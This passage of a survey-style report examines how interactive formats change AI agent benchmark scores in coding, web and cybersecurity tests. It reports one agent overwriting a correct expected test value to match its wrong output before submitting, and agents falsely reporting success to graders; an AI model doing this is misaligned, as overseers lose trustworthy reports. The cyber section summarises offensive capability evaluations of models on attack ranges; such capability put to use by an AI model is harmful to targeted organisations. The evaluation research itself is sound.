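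They also built a cheaper static version, in which each model uses recorded feedback to correct code that a weak model, CodeLlama 7B, wrote earlier. Rank correlations with the interactive version were between 0.82 and 0.99. With expert comments, however, GPT-4's 7-point interactive lead over GPT-4o disappeared in the static version, where GPT-4o scored 86.2% and GPT-4 85.9%. This may be because the static version measures how well a model repairs CodeLlama's mistakes, and a model may have more trouble detecting its own.

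*When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025) removed information as well as adding feedback. It shortened problems from three coding benchmarks to one sentence each, which often left out necessary details. A simulated user who had the full problem and a correct solution then commented on the model's code for up to five rounds. The table shows the average percentage of tests that code from ten models passed.

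| Format | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full problem, one attempt | 33.5 | 69.9 | 71.4 |
| Short problem, model criticises itself | 3.4 | 27.4 | 48.3 |
| Short problem, one-sentence comments | 27.1 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
| Short problem, paragraph of comments | 38.1 | 65.5 | 67.9 |
| Short problem, suggested code changes | 42.8 | 63.1 | 75.9 |
| Short problem, user rephrases it | 28.9 | 18.3 | 69.3 |

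Feedback made up for most of the missing information, and sometimes more than made up for it. Whether the interactive format raised or lowered scores depended on the kind of feedback and the benchmark, because the interactive version had a worse problem statement but a helpful user.

Pan and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the models' relative performance changes "radically". With suggested code changes, the paper's distance measure corresponds to an average move of between one and two places among the ten models, and the best models mostly stayed near the top. Some models moved four places on LiveCodeBench, but that part of the test had only 70 problems, so chance could explain some of the movement.

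They also found that code often improved after comments that were wrong about whether it worked, so part of the benefit of feedback may come from having another attempt. *Trace2Eval* (2026) controls for this by having each model revise the same work once with feedback and once with only the original request. It also found that the benefit of feedback depends on the harness. GLM-5.3's first versions scored almost the same in Claude Code and in OpenHands, an open-source harness, but its revised versions scored 7 points higher in Claude Code.

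### When the agent has to test its own code

In these benchmarks, the tester decides what feedback the model gets, but an engineer who asks an agent for a new program often has no tests to give it. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied this situation with 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method for calculating how structures bend, stretch or vibrate by dividing them into small pieces. Each of six models made five one-shot attempts at each task and five more in each of two harnesses where it could run code. One harness, SimpleAgent, lets a model run Python and submit its answer, and the other, OpenHands, adds a command line, file editing, a browser and other tools. The grader's tests stayed hidden, so the agents had to devise their own.

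| Model | One shot (%) | SimpleAgent (%) | OpenHands (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8 | 85.9 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4 | 72.9 | 52.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9 | 65.9 | 44.7 |

All six models scored higher with SimpleAgent than in one shot. DeepSeek gained 33 points and moved from last place to fourth, while the others gained between 2 and 11 points. DeepSeek's new lead over GLM and Luna is small enough to be chance, but it had trailed both by more than 20 points in one shot, so the one-shot scores were clearly a poor guide to how these models compare when they can run code. Feedback alone doesn't explain the gain, because the agents also had more computation and were told to test their work.

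Running code sometimes made results worse. Kimi K3 solved one task in all five one-shot attempts but used up its token budget on all five attempts in OpenHands. Luna went from five successes to none on another task, even though it submitted a program every time. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports that a model working as an agent needed 75 steps to match its score without the agent harness. The agent had to find the relevant code itself. A one-shot test can therefore overstate an agent's ability by supplying the right files, although it can also understate that ability by allowing no repairs.

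Hamdi and colleagues used language models to classify how the agents' own checks had failed for the 249 wrong programs that agents submitted. In 73% of cases, the checks covered too few situations. In 70%, the agent relied on general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, that a wrong program's output can also have. In 28%, the program and the test contained the same error. In one case, Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value in its test with one that matched its program's wrong output, then submitted the program.

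Models that wrote good tests on request did not always gain much from running their own code. Luna ranked third of 15 models when asked only for tests, but it gained less than 4 points from running its code. Noticing a gap in one's own reasoning may be harder than writing tests for a program someone else will supply.

A second model might notice such gaps. When GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them, 92.9% were correct, compared with one-shot scores of 82.4% for Astra and 87.1% for Fable. But the experiment did not include either model working alone with the ability to run code, so the improvement may come more from running the code than from adding a second model.

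### Asking about missing requirements

Running a program can't reveal a requirement that the client never mentioned, so the agent has to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed details from the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified and ran agents with the full report, with the shortened report, and with the shortened report plus a simulated user who could answer questions. Every model did better when it could ask than when it had only the shortened report. When they could ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report score, but Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own.

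These figures overstate what the agents would have done unprompted, because the instructions required them to ask questions. The models usually went ahead without asking when questions were optional. When they had to judge whether a report was complete, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were reasonably accurate, at 89% and 84%.

Newer models also perform much worse when requirements are missing. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent can question a simulated client without limit, and then has to build the software without further help. *SWE-Clar* tested nine models and compared three conditions for two of them.

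| Model | No questions (%) | Questions allowed (%) | All requirements given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

The scores without questions are so low partly because the missing details included how the tests would call the software, which an agent could hardly guess. The gap between the last two columns better reflects the agents' skill. Luna completed 75 of the tasks when it knew what the client wanted, but only 49 when it had to find out.

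The agents seem to have struggled mainly to get information from the client. In a separate run, Li and colleagues asked all nine models what the client required. When the client had fully disclosed a requirement missing from the original request, the models answered wrongly only 3% to 6% of the time, though some of their other answers were incomplete. The simulated client may have been easier to question than a real one, because a supervising model checked its every reply for accuracy and completeness.

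### Choosing what to find out

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei et al., 2026) isolates the search for information in three simple games. The model has a fixed number of queries, each query gets an accurate answer, and the score is the best result the model finds as a percentage of the best possible.

In HillSearch, the model picks a number between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve at that point. The curve has seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak. In TreeSearch, the model uncovers rewards along the branches of a tree. Some branches start with high rewards but end with low ones, and others do the reverse. In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 switches on or off and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition, which requires four particular switches to be set correctly. A random setting meets that condition one time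 in 16, so at least one of 24 random settings would meet it about 79% of the time.

The researchers compared the models with rules a few lines long. The rule for HillSearch spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range and uses the rest near the best point found so far. These rules beat every model tested on all three games. The table gives results with 48 queries, which the models used either in one run or in four separate runs of 12, keeping the best of the four results.

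| Game | GPT-5, one run (%) | GPT-5, four runs (%) | GPT-5 mini, one run (%) | GPT-5 mini, four runs (%) | Simple rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HillSearch | 72 | 75 | 77 | 91 | 97 |
| TreeSearch | 63 | 94 | 64 | 91 | 96 |
| MaxSatSearch | 78 | 76 | 67 | 67 | 84 |

The models tended to settle on an early success and search around it, a habit the games are designed to penalize. They gained less from extra queries than the simple rules did. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the results don't show how well a current model could do at its best. However, medium reasoning did not reliably help the smaller models, and GPT-5 mini's HillSearch score fell from 77% to 58% with it.

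Splitting 48 queries into four runs of 12 can help a player who gets stuck. If a run of 48 queries succeeds 30% of the time and a run of 12 succeeds 15% of the time, at least one of four short runs succeeds 1 − 0.85⁴ = 48% of the time. Splitting shouldn't help an ideal player, who could make the same queries in a single run and also learn from all the answers. Splitting often produced large gains in JafariRaviz and colleagues' tests. They report that it improved every model on every game, but their figures include some drops, such as GPT-5's on MaxSatSearch. For debugging, Adnan and Kuhn similarly propose deleting the conversation after a few failed repairs and starting again from the original problem.

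Summaries of the history also helped, although the researchers tested them on only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the full record with a summary every eight queries raised its HillSearch score from 33% to 62%. The summary listed the parts of the range that the model had not yet searched and included a question about whether it was stuck near a low hill. Because the summary supplied some of the planning, the improvement can't be attributed to a shorter history alone.

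These games do more than the coding tests to separate seeking feedback from using it. Their answers are accurate and easy to read, so a low score mostly reflects poor choices about what to ask next. In ConvCodeWorld, the model never has to choose what to ask, because the failed tests or comments arrive automatically. A high score there is good evidence that an agent can fix a fault it has been shown, but much weaker evidence that it would have found the fault by itself.

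## Website snapshots versus live websites

A live shopping site may change its prices, move its search box or start blocking automated visitors between tests, so a web agent that repeats the same actions may get different results. A coding agent that reruns the same program on the same files normally gets the same result. Testers can avoid the problem by giving the web agent a copy of the site, but the copy may leave out things that make real websites hard to use.

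### Four kinds of web test

Web agents can be tested on real, live websites or on three kinds of substitute. Recorded pages, as in Mind2Web, don't respond to the agent's clicks. Snapshots are saved copies of real pages that the agent can search and open in any order but can't change. Rebuilt sites are working imitations that the tester hosts. The best known are in WebArena, which has 812 tasks on a handful of sites.

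| Setting | Observations depend on actions | Changes persist | Feedback | Changes by itself | Others respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pages | no | no | no | no | no |
| Rebuilt sites | yes | yes | yes | rarely | rarely |
| Snapshots | yes | no | limited | no | no |
| Live sites | yes | yes, but testers usually prevent it | yes | yes | yes |

Live sites have all five properties of interaction, but tests on them often don't. A tester can't let every agent place real orders or apply for real jobs, so most live benchmarks only include tasks where agents find information. Rebuilt sites can therefore be better for testing tasks that make lasting changes. For example, in *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on a family of Microsoft web agents, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues built six imitation services, including email and a calendar. Agents can send messages in these services, and the team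 checks what changed in the service's database.

### Why scores fell from WebVoyager to Online-Mind2Web

By early 2025, OpenAI and Browser Use, a company that makes web agents, had each reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested whether web agents were that good by running six of them on Online-Mind2Web, their new benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. At least two people graded every run. The table shows the three agents that also had published WebVoyager scores.

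| Agent | WebVoyager, as reported (%) | Online-Mind2Web, graded by people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89 | 30.0 |
| OpenAI Operator | 87 | 61.3 |
| Agent-E | 73.2 | 28.0 |

Browser Use scored two points higher than Operator on WebVoyager but 31 points lower on the new benchmark. There it also scored slightly below the 30.7% achieved by SeeAct, the agent from early 2024 that Zheng and colleagues had tested on live sites.

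The drop in agents' performance is most likely due to harder tasks, fewer search shortcuts and stricter grading. The use of live websites can't explain it, because WebVoyager uses them too.

Xue and colleagues call a task easy if a person needed five steps or fewer and hard if they needed eleven or more. Operator completed 83% of the easy tasks, close to its WebVoyager score. Agent-E completed only 49% of them, according to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a tracker of published scores. If WebVoyager's tasks are about as hard as these easy ones, difficulty explains most of Operator's drop from its WebVoyager score but only about half of Agent-E's.

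To test for shortcuts, Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer. It solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22 of 100 from Online-Mind2Web. It solved nearly half of the easy tasks in the Online-Mind2Web sample, so its success on WebVoyager seems to be mostly another sign that WebVoyager's tasks are easy. In the main experiment, the researchers also told the agents not to use Google, whereas WebVoyager lets an agent leave the starting site.

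Grading probably matters too. WebVoyager's automatic grader, a language model, agreed with people on only about three quarters of runs. When it disagreed, it had often accepted an agent's false report of success. Browser Use had people correct the automatic verdicts, but only for runs the grader had marked as failed or unknown. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergence WebVoyager* that this procedure favours higher scores, because nobody checks the runs marked as successful. Browser Use also left out 55 tasks as impossible, although many were difficult but possible. Counting all 55 as failures would lower its score from 89% to 81%, so the exclusions account for only a small part of the gap.

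Akkil and colleagues' revision of WebVoyager is the clearest evidence that tasks and grading affect scores. They kept the benchmark's websites but rewrote unclear tasks, replaced some of the easiest and had two people review each run. Operator then scored 68.6%, about 18 points below the figure OpenAI had reported. Its success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. Some of the gap may reflect changes to Operator or the websites between the two tests, and OpenAI had left out some tasks without saying which.

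Scores on Online-Mind2Web have since risen sharply. Browser Use's chief executive, Magnus Müller, announced a score of 97% in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*. Steel.dev also lists the 93% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4, but warns that the two companies used different graders. Awadallah and colleagues got 83.4% from GPT-5.4 using Xue and colleagues' automatic grader and a harness that forbade some shortcuts. In the original study, the automatic grader disagreed with people on about one run in seven. Because reported scores were this high by April 2026, Online-Mind2Web can hardly separate the best agents in late 2026.

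### Completing orders and applications

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tests the kind of task that most live benchmarks avoid. Its 153 tasks on 144 live sites include buying goods, booking appointments and applying for jobs. The agent gets the user's details and works on the real site until it sends the request that would complete the task. Software in the browser blocks that request and records its contents. In trial runs by people, the software caught the final request on all 153 tasks.

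A grader based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares each run with a person's run on the same task. Sonnet was also the best of the eight models tested, but not because it graded itself, since human reviewers gave it a slightly higher score than the grader did.

| Model | ClawBench success (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3 |
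| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3 |

There were 68 tasks that none of the eight models solved. Newer models have replaced most of the eight, so the scores are a poor guide to current ability.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 66.4% on WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena, according to Neurohive's news report *ClawBench*. That is twice its score on the ClawBench benchmark. Zhang and colleagues see such gaps as evidence that success in controlled tests doesn't carry over to the real web. But the two benchmarks have different tasks, sites and graders, so no one can tell how much of the gap comes from using live sites.

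GPT-5.4's results show that such a comparison can mislead. It scored between 83% and 93% on Online-Mind2Web, which is also live, so the live web alone can't explain its 6.5% on ClawBench. On ClawBench, it averaged only 13 tool calls per task, while Sonnet and several other models made more than 50, and it ended 85 of its 153 runs itself. Most of its failures are therefore weak evidence of whether it could have operated the site had it continued.

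Six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation page and then stopped. Zhang and colleagues count this as failure, because the user had asked for the order. Awadallah and colleagues count a similar stop as a success in one of their tests when the agent would otherwise have to invent personal details. An agent trained to ask before spending money could do badly on ClawBench, even though many customers would approve of its asking.

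An agent can also reach the last step of a task and still fail. On a newer set of 130 tasks, TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard scores whether the agent sent the right kind of final request separately from whether it entered the right content. An order with the wrong delivery address would pass only the first check. One agent sent the right kind of request on 63 tasks but the right content on only 24.

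### Whose failure is it?

A failed run on a live site may not be the agent's fault. If the aim is to measure the agent's skill, how to treat the failure depends on its cause.

| Cause | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's error | The agent applies the wrong price filter | Count it as a failure |
| Blocked access | The site demands a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots | Try again, or report it separately |
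| Changed content | The site has removed a feature the task needs | Remove or replace the task for every agent |
| Outdated answer key | The grader expects last year's answer | Correct the key and grade again |
| Ambiguous task | "Book" a hotel could mean find one or reserve one | Reword the task and run it again |

Agents often make real errors. On Online-Mind2Web, 58% of Operator's errors were wrong or missing filters and sorting. But tasks also go out of date quickly. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the 2023 dataset Mind2Web and found that 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated reference solution.

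More than 75 WebVoyager tasks contain fixed dates, many of which have passed. Testers usually replace them with later dates, but a date eight months away can be harder to select than one next week because the agent may have to click through several months of a calendar. Akkil and colleagues therefore set each date a fixed number of days after the test. They also found that one company had changed a task from finding a five-star recipe to finding one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier.

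Blocked access is harder to deal with, because the scoring rule can change which agent wins. Suppose sites block agent A on 15 of 100 tasks, and it completes 60 of the other 85. They block agent B on only 5, and it completes 63 of the other 95. B wins by 63% to 60% if blocked tasks count as failures, but A wins by 71% to 66% if they are excluded.

| Scoring rule | Agent A (%) | Agent B (%) |
|---|---|---|
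| Blocked tasks count as failures | 60 | 63 |
| Blocked tasks left out | 71 | 66 |
| Possible range if nothing had been blocked | 60–75 | 63–68 |

A customer who wants the job done should care about the top row. A researcher comparing the agents' skill might prefer the middle row, but that comparison is fair only if the blocked tasks were about as hard as the rest. The bottom row doesn't depend on that condition, but here it doesn't show which agent is better.

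Akkil and colleagues allow a person to solve a CAPTCHA for the agent. They also allow a tester to repeat a run that failed because of an outside problem, but not one that failed because of the agent. Awadallah and colleagues first run each benchmark with Browserbase, a service that hosts browsers and reduces blocking, then rerun only the blocked tasks without it. Both methods are sensible ways to measure skill, but the scores may be too optimistic for a customer whose agent has no such help.

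### Holding the task fixed and changing the merchant

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, October 2026), from researchers at Evolutionairy AI, examines how websites treat agents. It reverses the usual design by keeping the method fixed and varying the merchant. The researchers sent two programs that openly identified themselves as automated to the home pages of 555 merchants. At 105 sites (19%), neither program could read the page. The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retailers and 43% for travel sites, although the sample included only 35 travel sites.

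Agents may thus be blocked far more often on a benchmark with many shopping and travel tasks than on one about sport. The researchers didn't send an undeclared visitor for comparison, so they can't say how many sites would have refused anyone connecting from the same place. Access can also change quickly. In a separate sample of 330 online stores, 13 had a change in access to the page with the offer between 7 and 8 October.

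The team examined four large merchants in more detail, choosing a specific purchase to attempt at each, with a budget and a refund condition. Three refused the programs that declared themselves automated but let in an AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser. Even then, none of the four sites published enough information to confirm that its offer met all the buyer's conditions. One subscription service didn't state its hardware, shipping or tax costs on any page before its order form, which it asks automated visitors not to open.

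Missing information is therefore another cause of failure, which a better agent can't always fix. An agent that tells the user it can't determine the total may be right, yet a grader who expects a purchase would fail it. The problem may be common, since an automated procedure found enough information to work out the full price at only 18 of the 330 stores. However, an audit found that the procedure often missed terms that were on the page.

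### Older and newer versions of the same site

On a live site, it is hard to tell whether an agent's score changed because of a redesign or because of new content. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) solves this by rebuilding an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six versions each, ranging from early-web styles to modern pages with pop-up adverts. The articles, products and tasks stay the same. Each version has 103 test tasks, and people completed 97% of them.

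The design mattered more when the model received labelled screenshots than when it received a text outline of each page. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small model that can read both text and images, completed 19% to 28% of tasks across the six versions with text outlines and 3% to 21% with screenshots. Chance could explain much of the variation with text, but is unlikely to explain all of the variation with screenshots.

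Ishmam and Marino also trained a small text-only model, Qwen-3 4B, on different versions. The table shows its success rate (%) on each version. Version 1 has the oldest style.

| Versions used in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

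Training only on version 1 barely improved the model's success on that version and roughly halved it on versions 5 and 6. Training on five versions improved success on every version, including version 6, which wasn't in the training set. That training set also had about five times as many examples, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

A developer who trains and tests an agent on one frozen copy of a website could easily miss this weakness. But these models are small and the versions cover decades of web design, so a strong current agent would probably lose much less performance after an ordinary redesign.

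### Replacing live pages with saved ones

In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to a matched comparison of live sites and snapshots. They ran the same models in the same harness on two sets of research tasks, once with live web access and once with saved pages. In both conditions the agents searched for information and did not have to fill in forms or complete purchases.

| Tasks | Model | Live web (%) | Saved pages (%) |
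|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5 | 59.0 |
| BFCL Web Search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0 | 78.5 |
| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3 | 33.3 |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o mini | 30.6 | 68.3 |

All four models scored higher on saved pages than on live websites, by 7 to 38 points. The order within each pair stayed the same, but Gemini's lead over Qwen shrank from 46.5 points to 19.5, while GPT-4o mini's lead over Llama grew from 4 points to 35. Someone who saw only the live scores would have thought GPT-4o mini and Llama were about equally good.

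The run records show some of the reasons. On the live web, some pages had disappeared, some sites returned empty or garbled text to automated visitors, and some pages had so many adverts and menus that the agent reached its reading limit. Qwen read about 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task with saved pages, compared with 127,000 on the live web. But clutter can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o mini gained the most from saved pages while reading about the same amount in both conditions.

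The saved pages also made searching easier. Zhu and colleagues built the collection from the sources that the benchmarks list as references, then checked it by hand, so an agent searching it had far fewer irrelevant pages to deal with than on the open web. The agent would probably have scored higher on the saved pages even if no live page had ever changed or blocked it. Zhu and colleagues rightly warn against attributing the gap in scores to the web's instability.

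### Reproducibility against realism

A snapshot or rebuilt site is usually the better choice for a developer who wants to know whether a new model is better than the last one. The developer can repeat a failed run under the same conditions, and a change in score can't come from a change in the website. But freezing the website doesn't fix scoring errors. In WebArena results that Xue and colleagues cite, people judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had completed 55% of a sample of tasks, while the official scoring script gave it 31%.

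A company that wants to know whether an agent can book its customers' travel will find live tests hard to avoid. A rebuilt site would leave out most of the blocking that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues found, and a snapshot wouldn't let the agent make a booking. Zhang and colleagues keep a video and a log of every ClawBench run, so others can check an old verdict after the site has changed. But these records can't show how a newer agent would have done on the same day. A fairer comparison would run both agents on each task on the same day and from the same location, but a leaderboard that collects scores over many months can't do this.

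Live benchmarks also need repairs, and each repair method has a drawback. In *WebRetriever*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) plan to replace obsolete tasks on their 800 sites with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark the same size, but old and new scores no longer refer to the same tasks. Akkil and colleagues recommend deleting tasks that have become impossible and recalculating every earlier score without them. This keeps the comparison fair, but the remaining tasks will tend to come from the websites that change least, so the benchmark may gradually become easier than the web it is meant to represent.

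## Cybersecurity tests: questions, isolated challenges and networks

To judge how much harm a model could do, AI companies and governments test whether AI agents can break into computer systems. The tests range from multiple-choice questions to authorised attacks on real organisations. Most of them lack a security team that could notice the agent, work out what it is doing and try to stop it.

| Format | What it adds | What it usually leaves out |
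|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Recall of facts and concepts | Any action |
| Isolated challenges | Actions and feedback on one small target | Doubt about whether there is a flaw to find |
| Known flaws in real software | Large, complicated programs | Some or all of the search for the flaw |
| Simulated networks | Many linked steps, lasting changes, machines hidden from view | Defenders and ordinary users |
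| Defended networks | Opponents who respond | Ordinary users |
| Authorised tests on real networks | Great size, irrelevant detail and flaws that nobody planted | Defenders who behave as they normally would |

### Questions and isolated challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent attacks a deliberately vulnerable program or machine and proves its success by submitting a hidden string, the flag. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, tested some of the same models on both knowledge questions and capture-the-flag challenges. CyberMetric has multiple-choice questions on subjects such as cryptography and network security, while Cybench is a widely used set of capture-the-flag challenges. The last column covers ten small simulated systems. The two alias models come from the researchers' own company, Alias Robotics.

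| Model | CyberMetric (%) | Cybench (%) | Simulated systems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89 | 31 | 50 |
| alias0 | 88 | 14 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88 | 10 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 28 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 46 | 50 |

Four models scored within two points of each other on the questions, but alias1 solved three times as many Cybench challenges as Qwen3-32B. The question scores would therefore have been almost no help in choosing among these models. The two benchmarks cover different material, so test format alone does not explain the gap.

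Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 switch order between the last two columns. This is weak evidence of a rank reversal, because a 10-point difference probably amounts to one system out of ten.

Cybench no longer separates the best models either. Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in it, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### Known flaws in real software

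Some benchmarks replace the invented targets with real programs that have known flaws. ExploitBench gives the model a vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public version.

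A test that supplies the flaw doesn't measure whether the model could have found it, and a model's skill at finding flaws may not match its skill at exploiting them. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had improved at identifying vulnerabilities but was still far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The company's models otherwise rank in a fairly stable order across tests. The later Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests that Anthropic reported for it.

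The clearest comparison across formats comes from the security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI to test two of OpenAI's models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers isolated challenges, multi-stage scenarios, and tasks on real software and hardware with no planted flaws.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated: network attacks | 94 | 100 |
| Isolated: finding and exploiting flaws | 85 | 100 |
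| Isolated: evasion | 51 | 52 |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27 | 59 |
| Real software and hardware | 15 | 38 |

GPT-5.6 Sol already scored close to the maximum on two of the three kinds of isolated challenge, so GPT-6 Astra could score only slightly higher on them. On the multi-stage scenarios and the real systems, GPT-6 Astra scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Irregular also sorted the 226 tasks on real systems by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the "Easy" tasks and 17% of the "Hard" ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on "Hard" tasks than on "Medium" ones. Neither model solved any tasks in the top category, "Elite". Testers evidently have trouble predicting how hard a task will be for a model, at least when they haven't designed the flaw themselves.

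### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network that an agent has to work through in many linked steps. The agent sees only the machines it has reached so far, and each success may give it access to others.

The best-documented ranges belong to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and around 20 machines, according to The Decoder. A person would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

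AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for two models on both isolated tasks and ranges. Six of the isolated tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at all six, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in every attempt at five. On the range The Last Ones, however, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts per model are too few to establish which is better at the range, but both failed there far more often than on the isolated tasks.

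Small differences in reliability can have this effect because mistakes add up over many steps, as they do for phone agents. If steps are independent and can't be retried, an agent that succeeds at 98.4% of steps will complete all 32 about 60% of the time, and one that succeeds at 96.3% will do so about 30% of the time, even though the two would look almost the same on isolated challenges.

Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol averaged 94% on Irregular's isolated network attacks, so a buyer who had seen only that score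 would hardly have expected it to fail on Zero Energy.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, so the test cannot show which model is more reliable. However, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

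Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started as intruders with a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they could get in. This may partly explain why it looks more alarming than the findings of Irregular, which saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets.

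### What defenders change

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders. The agent loses only time when it makes a clumsy attempt in a range like this, whereas on a defended network each suspicious action gives the security team another chance to notice the intrusion.

Suppose each suspicious action has a 1% chance of prompting a response that ends the attack. An agent that needs 50 such actions will get through about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), while one that needs 200 will get through only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). Both could score perfectly on an undefended range. AISI has acknowledged that its ranges lacked penalties for setting off alerts. Counting the alerts in each run would help distinguish two such agents, even without a live defender.

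Another reason for caution is that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had nearly the same results on Irregular's evasion challenges, even though their results on undefended networks were very different. If "evasion" means avoiding detection, as it usually does in this field, the skill that matters most against a security team barely changed between the two models.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) measured the effect of opposition more directly by running the same attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, had solved 93% of Cybench at the first attempt. It had an hour to collect flags from the machines.

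| Defence | Flags taken, 6 machines | Flags taken, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender in charge of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Defending every machine stopped the attacker completely, but defending only one made little difference on the larger network, because the attacker could use other machines like it. The paper's headline claim, that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, applies only to the better set-ups. Its measure of defensive success is also generous, since it counts every flag the attacker failed to take. A defender on the larger network scores 33% when the attacker takes 20 flags, the same number the attacker took with no defender.

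The zeros probably overstate what a real security team could achieve. On the larger network, the defenders won by making every server unreachable, which in a real company would also have shut out customers and staff. The attack-and-defence contests in CAIBench address this by awarding points for keeping services running and deducting them when services fail. The defenders also had a full description of the network and administrator passwords. An hour is also short for such an attack, given how long the Astra models needed on Zero Energy.

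The results were mixed on two commercial ranges that were more realistic, where there was no time limit but the defender had a 30-minute head start. On one, the defender reduced the number of machines the attacker controlled from all 16 to none. On the other, a defender running on Opus 4.6 reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%, but a smaller model in the same role made no difference.

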